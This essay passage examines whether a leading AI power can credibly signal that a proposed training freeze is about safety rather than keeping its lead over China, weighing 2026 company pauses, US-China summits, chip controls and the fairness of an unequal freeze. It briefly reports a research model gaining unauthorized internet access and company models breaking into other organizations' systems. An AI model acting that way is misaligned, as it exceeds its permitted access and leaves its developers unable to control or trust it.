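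Andrew Kydd applied the same reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He argued that a gesture must require too large a sacrifice for a state that plans to exploit the other side, but one small enough for an honest state to risk when it is also unsure of the other side. Suppose a working freeze is worth 50 to a sincere leader, and an insincere one would gain 20 by carrying on while its rival stopped. Both would make a gesture that meant giving up 10, so it would prove little. Only the sincere leader would give up 30, which would make that gesture convincing. But if each leader sees only a 40% chance that the rival will respond, a sincere leader will give up no more than 20 and an insincere one no more than 8, so neither will make the larger gesture.

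In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested how rivals who mistrust each other could begin making concessions. One side announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule and makes them easy to check. It invites the other side to match them but does not wait for agreement. It keeps enough force to defend itself throughout, and makes larger concessions only if the other side responds. But an insincere state can make small concessions too, because it loses little by them, so the early ones will not convince a suspicious rival.

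### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union had wanted to negotiate over chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it accepted a ban on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks.

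The convention had no inspections, although it looked like a success for one-sided restraint. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that hid a large part of an expanding weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

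Nixon was sincere in renouncing biological weapons, but the United States was giving up something it hardly wanted. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that smaller countries could afford biological weapons and that their spread would erode an American advantage, so the United States stood to gain if others renounced them too. A Soviet planner could therefore explain the decision without supposing that the Americans had become any less hostile.

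Some Soviet officials did not believe that the American programme had ended. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he assumed it was still running until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found nothing. The United States may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that secret work was continuing. A visit in 1973 might have corrected that belief, but it might not have stopped the Soviet programme, which had its own supporters in the military.

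The United States lost little from Soviet cheating because it did not want the weapons anyway. A leader that agreed to stop developing AI on the same terms could lose much more if a rival cheated.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said the moratorium would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused and called the offer propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. It also wanted to keep testing its own weapons, and did so more than twenty times during the moratorium.

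Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and also allowed American monitoring near the main Soviet test site, a concession that was harder to dismiss. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the site. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspection for forty years, so admitting the seismologists meant giving up something that a longer break from testing did not.

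The American government kept testing, but some legislators changed their position. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests for a year if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure that October, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a pause of more than eighteen months that the United States had not joined.

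Gorbachev eventually persuaded many people in the West that he was sincere, but Kydd credits mostly his larger concessions. In December 1987 he signed a treaty on medium-range missiles under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States and both sides accepted inspectors. He then withdrew from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut half a million troops. An aggressive government would have wanted to keep those forces.

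Monitoring made Gorbachev's restraint believable, but it didn't make the United States reciprocate. A leader in AI should therefore decide in advance how long it will hold back if others don't. Neither case shows what would happen if a leader gave up an advantage it badly wanted to keep, because Nixon gave up weapons of little use and the Soviet Union was not ahead in weapons design.

### What American companies did in 2026

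OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI couldn't recover the eleven days, but they were only about 5% of a seven-month lead, and the other American companies kept working.

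OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI probably lost some revenue, but it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. A company can also use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one, so the American lead in unreleased models could have grown while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1.

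OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in July after their models broke into other organizations' systems. According to the Center for American Progress, they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause to let safety research catch up. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to stop after such a break-in. These pauses are good evidence that the companies thought something was wrong, but weaker evidence of whether they would stop for months when nothing had gone wrong yet.

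Anthropic's use of outside evaluators is a better signal because the commitment is ongoing. Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had begun working inside the company, as he had promised in September. If Anthropic now hid a dangerous result, the people it had invited in might contradict it. This makes the arrangement closer to a tied-hands signal than a sunk-cost one. The signal's value to China depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and whether Anthropic could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

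In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If the customers it lost went to OpenAI or Google, the sacrifice hurt Anthropic but did not reduce the United States' lead over China. He also argues that a company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. That may be true, but an insincere leader would make the same argument, so making it is not evidence of sincerity.

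A Chinese official deciding whether to accept a freeze needs to know what the American government would do. Suppose an American company would pause after an accident 60% of the time if its government were sincere and 55% of the time if it were not. A pause should then raise the official's estimate that the government is sincere from 30% to about 32%. It could raise their estimate of the danger by much more, because the company has accepted a loss in response to a problem with its own system.

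### What the American government restricted in private

The US government restricted its own companies in 2026, but did much of it in secret. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models that exempted Chinese open models. US controls kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. As a result, Chinese models faced fewer restrictions in the American market than American models did.

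In August, the Chinese state broadcaster demanded proof that American companies were under the same rules. China can't check a secret licensing system, so the Center for American Progress is too generous in thinking that the United States has mostly met this demand. A public law in Illinois is easier to check, but it won't require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028.

Osgood's rule that a state should announce its concessions applies here. A government that restrains its companies in secret may make them safer, but it gives up most of the diplomatic benefit.

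### The summits and the incident channel

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the September meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On the day of the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks do not quite match that. He said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as some openness to setting boundaries.

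Two days later both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue to begin by November. Analysts thought these steps were worthwhile, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents they would report or what they would disclose.

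The channel is useful, but it is a weak signal of the leader's sincerity because the leader gives up nothing, and even an insincere leader would want to hear about its rival's accidents. The way the two sides use the channel could tell them more. If the United States promptly reported an embarrassing failure that China could not have discovered, it would give up some secrecy, and China would have a reason to take the next report seriously.

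On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of everyone and that he wanted to "keep it that way". An insincere leader would want to keep the lead, but so would a president who thought the danger was small, as Trump said he did. His statement is strong evidence that he was not ready to offer a freeze, but weaker evidence that American warnings are a trick, since he was rejecting those warnings too.

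Bessent sounded more cooperative on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If each government explained its tests in detail, the other could judge whether those tests supported the safety claims.

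### Chip controls on the way to Shenzhen

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to target data centres in third countries, where Chinese companies had been renting American chips they could not legally buy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify the users. Sellers also need additional licences to supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

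The new rule will cost American chip companies sales, but it protects the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably take it as evidence that the American government values staying ahead more than the money. Still, a sincere leader might also tighten controls while there was no verified freeze. Suppose a sincere leader would do so 60% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time. The new rule should then lower the official's estimate of sincerity slightly, from 30% to about 24%.

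Although the timing looks like an insult, it may reflect pressure on the administration at home over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the United States had been holding back for the sake of the relationship without telling anyone, so China could hardly give it credit.

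The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was friendly. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). But Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). He told an interviewer that he and Xi wanted minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

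One more specific agreement covered military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI and did not want AI to take major military actions on its own. He stressed that this had nothing to do with competition. That made it easier to agree on but less informative about a freeze. Either side would find it very hard to check the other's compliance, because an officer who approves whatever a program recommends looks much the same from outside as one who thinks about it. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

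| Act in 2026 | Who bore the cost | Effect on the American lead | Could China check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's eleven-day pause | OpenAI | A few days at most | Not independently |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Little or none | Only that no release took place |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | None | Through what they publish |
| Incident channel and dialogue | Neither side, so far | None | Yes |
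| Human control of military AI | Both armed forces, if they comply | None | Hardly |
| Chip rule of 16 November | American chip sellers | Protects it | Yes |

By December the American government had not given up any of the national lead to reassure China. Companies sacrificed the most through restraint, and this mainly affected their positions relative to one another.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

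The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would give up much of the American lead in AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If Congress passed it, American companies would have to stop whether or not China did, and China could read the law and watch American courts apply it.

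An insincere leader would be very unlikely to pass that law. But any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so for now the bill shows its sponsors' views and not those of the United States. Trump opposes strong regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

The bill does give China some information about what American voters might accept. KSL reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. A bipartisan majority for even that ban would be a far better signal than any of the summits.

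### Further steps, starting with the best

The leader would give up the least by publishing research on controlling AI. The Center for American Progress suggests that this might benefit the United States even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could build the methods into open models that people use worldwide. Osgood would probably have approved of this step, but a convincing signal requires a larger sacrifice. Four larger steps differ in how much they would reveal and how badly they could go wrong. The best order for taking them depends on the size of the lead and how well each side can check the other.

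The leader could open its own sites first, inviting Chinese inspectors to count the chips and measure the electricity use at a few of its largest data centres. It would lose some secrecy and might expose weaknesses in its security. China would learn that the leader was willing to be checked, and would have a baseline for noticing later training runs. China could exploit this by collecting intelligence and then refusing to open its own sites. The leader could limit the loss by starting with buildings and power meters, keeping inspectors away from code and models, and ending the visits if China hadn't responded within six months. Alibek's tour supports taking this step first, because it convinced him of something that twenty-two years of American statements had not. But inspectors at declared sites can't rule out a hidden one, so China would also want chip sales records.

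**Easing chip controls as verification grows** would answer the pretext objection most directly, since a leader that cared only about staying ahead would not help its rival catch up. It would also give up the most lasting advantage. The rival could buy as many chips as possible and then leave the agreement, and nobody could get the chips back. Renting would be safer, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. The United States could allow Chinese companies to rent chips for running existing models, which a freeze would permit, and check that they weren't training new ones. The November rule makes such rentals harder, but its requirement to identify users would be the natural starting point for supervising them.

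Easing the controls might win less goodwill than it would have a year ago. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China has ordered few of them while it builds up its own industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If China is willing to do without American chips, it may value equal treatment more than the chips, and permission to rent them could look like another form of dependence.

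**Binding itself by law.** Congress could pass limits on training that took effect only when China adopted similar ones, with penalties for American companies that broke them. A leader that expected to comply would lose little except flexibility, so it would give up less this way than by easing controls. Passing the law would show that support for a freeze extended beyond one president. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that combines risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits and pacing. Chinese observers would notice, however, that Congress can repeal a law and a president can enforce it half-heartedly.

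Americans would have the opposite worry, that courts would hold the United States to its limits while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore its own. Ending the limits automatically after a confirmed Chinese violation would reduce that risk, but both sides would need to trust whoever confirmed it. Without inspections, each government could accuse the other of a violation whenever the law became inconvenient. A law therefore ranks below the two steps that build verification, even though drafting could start immediately.

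If the United States halted AI development completely before China did, that would be the clearest sign that its government feared the results of further development, but also the riskiest. If China continued at the pace the United States had been setting, a three-month halt would cut a seven-month lead to four months, and a seven-month halt would eliminate it. Outsiders also might not be able to tell that anyone had stopped, because the leading companies' strongest models are unreleased.

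A short halt would be much more useful after inspectors had arrived. The leader might stop its largest training runs for six weeks, let Chinese experts confirm it, and offer to continue the halt if China stopped as well. That would still risk a repeat of 1985, when the other side carried on. With a seven-month lead, the United States could lose six weeks and still be ahead, and it would learn whether China was willing to stop. If the two countries were almost level, even a sincere leader might refuse to halt, so the trailing state should be slower to treat a refusal as proof of bad faith.

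### What a trailing state could offer in return

China can also signal good faith by offering to give something up. Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't, and China could test his sincerity by offering to pause. If it proposed an inspected six-week halt to its own largest training runs, on condition that the United States joined, the administration would need a different reason to refuse.

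China's recent conduct is mixed evidence. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but it doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

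A Chinese company could obey all of these rules and still train any model it liked, so the draft isn't evidence that China would slow down. It does show that the Chinese government is willing to limit the spread of AI and is building the offices and paperwork to do so. It also makes it harder for China to object in principle when the United States justifies its own controls on security grounds, although the American controls do far more to hold back a rival.

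China would sacrifice the most, and reassure the Americans most, by limiting its releases of open models. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's safety framework already lists the dangers of such releases. If Beijing held back its strongest open models until they passed tests agreed on by both countries, it would give up part of its appeal to developing countries and some of its companies' best advertising.

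China could also let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres. This might be harder for Beijing than for Washington, since a trailing state may not want its rival to know how far behind it is, or how many smuggled chips it has. Taking small steps in turn would limit what either side could lose, as it might have done under the Baruch Plan. China might open one site to inspectors after the United States opened one, then delay an open release after the United States allowed a supervised rental.

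## Whether a true and sincere safety reason is enough

Suppose the leader takes all of these steps and shows beyond doubt that the next AI systems could cause a catastrophe, that a freeze would make one much less likely, and that this is why the leader wants a freeze. The objection that safety is a pretext then fails. A trailing state could still object, because being right about the risk doesn't settle who should bear the burden of a freeze or who has the right to order one.

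### Buchanan and Keohane's tests applied to a freeze

The three tests that Buchanan and Keohane propose for global institutions apply to conduct, not motives. The more fully an institution passes them, the stronger its claim to obedience.

*Minimal moral acceptability* rules out institutions that persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. Keeping a country second in AI violates none of these rights, so a freeze can be unequal and still meet this standard. A poor country might object that the freeze denies its people the medicines that better AI would have brought. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means giving an institution a duty just because it has the resources to perform it. Their warning would answer a demand that the freeze's governing body supply AI to everybody, but it is a weaker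 answer to a country that wants to build its own AI and can't because of the freeze.

A freeze is more likely to fail this test because of how it is enforced. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests monitoring where researchers who used to do banned work are employed. A government that already jails dissidents could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues admit this, but think a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of tyranny.

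*Comparative benefit* requires an institution to provide something that people could not get without it. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits without excessive losses from switching. If the danger is real, an unequal freeze is much better than an open race by this test. It is harder to compare with an equally safe but fairer freeze, which may only distribute the same benefits differently. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge a related gap. An institution that respects basic rights can still face the complaint that rich countries dominate it and take an unjustifiably large share of its benefits, and people disagree about how unfair an institution must be to lose its legitimacy. But if a trailing state would cheat less under fairer terms, those terms would also be safer, and this test would favour them.

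*Institutional integrity* fails when there is an egregious gap between what an institution professes and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers with powerful patrons. A freeze authority would fail in the same way if it searched Chinese data centres but not American ones. The leader's sincerity at signing would not prevent that, because later governments would run the freeze. American policy advice already mixes safety with keeping the lead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* urges Washington both to deter rivals' destabilizing AI projects and to maintain "our edge in the AI race". A government can honestly pursue both goals, but an authority that professed only safety while serving both would lack integrity.

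Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to be accountable to the right people. Accountability requires standards, the information needed to apply them, and some power to penalize failure. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Scher and colleagues' draft has the same weakness. The United States and China would pay for the regular budget, receive everything the technical body learned, and be able to dismiss its head. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the two governments could ignore.

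Outsiders also need enough information to challenge an institution's goals. A freeze authority could not publish research that would help someone break the freeze, but it could publish how many inspections it carried out, its votes and its reasons for changing a threshold. If it persistently refused, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate. They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

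Buchanan and Keohane's last requirement is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They do not require every state's consent, because that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. On this view, China's refusal would not make a freeze illegitimate, but refusals by India, Japan and most of Europe probably would. This is awkward for the Chinese government, which has made the pretext objection most prominently, and convenient for an American government that would rather negotiate only with its friends. But Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of democracies is sufficient, partly because democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. The interests of 1.4 billion Chinese people still count, even if their government's consent confers no legitimacy.

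### Nye's defence of nuclear inequality

The political scientist Joseph Nye defended the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). He argued that most states accepted it because nobody knew how to abolish nuclear weapons soon, and the only other form of equality, leaving every state free to build them, would be more dangerous for the weak as well as the strong.

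Nye did not think this excused everything the nuclear powers did. In that article and in his book *Nuclear Ethics*, published the following year, he made their privilege conditional on keeping the weapons only for self-defence, taking special care to lower the risk of nuclear war, and relying on them less over time.

The argument applies well to AI. If an uncontrolled system could kill people everywhere, a trailing state is safer when it is behind a leader that has stopped than when it is level with a leader that is still racing. Under Nye's conditions, the leader could not use its better models to coerce other states, and it would have to guard them closely against theft and accidents. Its advantage would also have to matter less over time. A freeze that only held the gap in place for decades would do poorly on that last condition.

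Nye was also defending a policy he had helped to make. He disclosed in *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* that, as a State Department official, he had been responsible for much of what he was discussing. Carr would have expected an official of a satisfied power to find its privileges reasonable, though Nye's involvement doesn't make his argument wrong.

Ukraine's experience is a harder problem for Nye. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to return the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, in exchange for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its sovereignty and borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) called it too simple to think that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe, and argued that all countries gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own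 arsenals. He may be right about all countries taken together, but a trailing state would learn from Ukraine that conditions on a stronger state's behaviour are worth little if nobody can enforce them.

Other critics object even when the weaker party does benefit. Suppose a man is drowning and the only boat owner nearby will rescue him in exchange for his farm. The man should accept, since his life matters more to him than his farm, but most people would say that the boat owner had wronged him. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal of this kind can benefit both sides and still take unfair advantage of one. Nye's comparison shows that the weaker states had good reason to sign. To show that the terms did not wrong them, he must also show that the nuclear powers could not safely have offered better ones.

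France made a similar complaint in the 1960s. Its embassy in Washington wrote that France opposed proliferation but that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). France was about to be one of the privileged states, so it was not complaining about its own rank. Singh made the same complaint from outside that group when he used the phrase "nuclear apartheid". According to New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots*, most nuclear powers now seem to agree publicly that the arrangement is unfair.

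An AI freeze could avoid part of this complaint by giving every state the same legal limits, but it could still resemble the boat owner's bargain. If the leader could make everyone just as safe on fairer terms but insisted on keeping its lead, it would be using the danger to demand more in return for its agreement.

### What an emergency can excuse

The emergency argument for an unequal freeze is that if the danger is great enough and time is short, a trailing state should accept unfair terms, because the alternative may be that nobody survives. Similarly, a ship's captain in a storm may throw one merchant's cargo overboard to save the vessel without first asking whether that is fair to the merchant.

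Buchanan and Keohane think that in extraordinary circumstances an institution may fail one or two of their tests and still be legitimate. There must be no feasible alternative institution, having no institution must be grim enough, and there must be reason to believe that the institution has the means and the political will to correct its failing. The danger from AI could make having no institution grim enough. But the exception would not cover a freeze if a fairer one became feasible, or if the leader never intended to correct the inequality.

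Maritime law also limits what an emergency can justify. A captain may throw a merchant's goods overboard to save the ship, but under an old rule called general average, everyone whose property is saved must share the loss with him. If the ship and all its cargo are worth 1,000 and the captain throws away goods worth 100, each owner bears a tenth of the value of their own property. The merchant who owned the goods loses 10, and the others pay him 90.

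Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that either an unequal freeze or an equal one would reduce it to 5%. That risk is a strong reason to freeze, but not a reason to prefer the unequal freeze. Now suppose the equal freeze would take another year to negotiate, and racing during that year would add 4 percentage points of risk. The unequal freeze is the right choice while talks on the equal one continue. But the leader would have a motive to let those talks drag on, so the safety argument for the unequal freeze is much weaker if the leader alone controls their pace.

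A leader may reply that equality is itself unsafe, since a common ceiling would let a second country build systems as dangerous as the leader's. This is a good reply if the leader's present models are dangerous. Suppose each country that holds such models adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Two holders then add about 4 points, which is worse than the 2 from one holder. But if no country held them, they would add no risk, so by the same reasoning the leader should shut down its own models. If the leader says it needs them for medicine or business, it is no longer arguing from safety, and China has the same needs.

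### Two freezes that cut risk equally

Two hypothetical treaties have the same cap on training and the same inspectors, and each reduces the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Under the open treaty, China can buy American chips for running existing models, subject to inspection. Under the restricted treaty, the United States keeps its chip controls, so Chinese hospitals and companies can use much less AI. If this is a loss of 5 for China, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, China bears that loss and nobody is safer than under the open treaty.

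The shared danger cannot justify that difference. The leader might answer that the two treaties don't cut risk equally, because China could stockpile chips, leave the freeze and race ahead. That is a proper safety reason, and China can weigh it. If the controls reduce the risk by one more percentage point, to 4%, China gains 1 from the added safety and loses 5 from the restrictions. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the scale assumes, China gains 10 and should prefer the restricted treaty. The leader would still have to show that a milder measure, such as renting out chips under supervision, wouldn't provide the same protection.

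The leader might also say that chips help China build weapons and watch its citizens. This may be a good reason for export controls, but it would be just as good even if AI could never escape human control. The leader should defend those controls separately, not as part of what China owes the world for the world's survival.

The leader could also say that no country owes its rival chips. In an open race this is a fair answer, because the rival is free to make up for the shortage with better models. A freeze takes away that freedom, so a leader that asks China to stop training will find it harder to justify still withholding chips.

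Scher and colleagues' draft falls between the two treaties. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, with tracking. Selling the machines that make chips would require the agreement of both the United States and China, for the safety reason that a country could use them to build a chip industry and then withdraw. The rule applies to both countries. If the Netherlands joined, China could block a shipment of Dutch chip-making machines to Arizona as easily as the United States could block one to Shanghai. The United States and its allies would start with far more machines, but the rule would at least restrict their expansion too.

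### Who decides when the freeze begins and ends

Under the draft, the United States and China would decide almost everything. The agreement has no end date and both countries must approve any amendment, so either could keep the whole world under the freeze after the other had concluded that the danger was over. The two vetoes are equal in law, but they favour the country happier with the status quo, which is likely to be the leader. Making the freeze lapse unless members renewed it, or letting trailing states catch up to an agreed level, might fix part of this.

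With China on the council, the states outside it would have the strongest complaint. India or France might hope to build advanced AI one day, and both would live under limits set by two rivals. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in their plan reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities". The council could grow, but they want few members because each one makes the rules slower to change. That is a sensible reason to let a small body lower a threshold overnight, but a poor reason to exclude everyone else from deciding when the freeze should end, because that decision could take months without much harm.

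States with no frontier developers share the catastrophic risk but have less at stake in inspections. A global catastrophe would kill people in Kenya as surely as people in California, but Kenya has few data centres to inspect. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, law is illegitimate when people with unequal stakes get equal votes. By that standard, Kenya should have a full say in how much risk the world accepts and a smaller say in how inspectors count chips, but the draft would give it no vote on either.

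Lefkowitz thinks that a system of negotiated agreements handles unequal stakes better than a global democracy would, because states have some moral freedom to decide whether to join. This argument supports a freeze only if states have a real option to refuse. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak states freely consent even to the World Trade Organization, since staying out would do them serious harm. Under the draft, a country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. Its signature would therefore be weak evidence that it accepted the terms, because it might have signed only to avoid those penalties.

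### Force and sanctions against states that refuse

Lee (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, separates two questions that governments often treat as one: whether a state may acquire nuclear weapons, and what other states may do to stop it. Similarly, a country might be wrong to build superintelligence, but other countries could still be wrong to bomb that country to prevent it.

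The draft treaty would explicitly allow a member to take "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, it would have to explain them publicly, and it could not use them to take territory or change a regime. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed the banned work.

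These powers would apply to states that never signed, so consent can't justify them. The draft justifies them as self-defence, which is a serious argument if the danger is real. A householder who refuses to join the village fire brigade still has no right to light a bonfire against a neighbour's thatch, and the neighbours may put it out. But the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence when "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this covers attacks that have not happened yet, and even the broad readings would be hard to apply to a training run.

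The draft also makes force too easy to justify. It presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a government that trained a model in its national language just above those limits, at a scale companies were already exceeding in 2025. Any member could act on its own judgment. The council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Even a sincere leader can misread intelligence reports, and it should not be the one to judge whether it did.

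Self-defence also justifies less than supporters of enforcement may want. It might permit force against a state about to finish a dangerous system, but it gives no reason to punish a state that has no such project for refusing to sign. It also would not justify sanctions on a country that rejected a treaty run by the United States and China but stayed below the ceiling and let neutral inspectors confirm this, because those sanctions would protect the council's authority rather than anyone's life.

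In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail without the threat of force. They think major powers should deter one another's bids for AI dominance, without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and don't intend the standoff to last. They would combine it with export controls to keep AI chips away from dangerous groups, and with efforts to make the United States more competitive.

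Their plan is fairer than it first appears, because each side can threaten the other. The leader is closest to superintelligence, so its data centres would be the obvious first target, and China could threaten them without anyone's permission. But states would hold back because they feared an attack, not because they had a duty to obey. Hurd would expect this to produce heavy spying, and little restraint whenever a project seemed safe from discovery.

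Deterrence may also be unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a promising strategy, but warns that it would probably slow progress without halting it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states are likely to threaten sabotage in any case, so it is better to adopt measures that make the threats more stable.

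They may be right about what states would do. But even when one state may permissibly stop another's dangerous project, it does not gain the right to make rules for that state. Villagers who put out a neighbour's bonfire do not gain authority over his property. A trailing state that fully accepted the safety case might owe it to the rest of the world to halt its most dangerous work, but have no further obligation to the leader.
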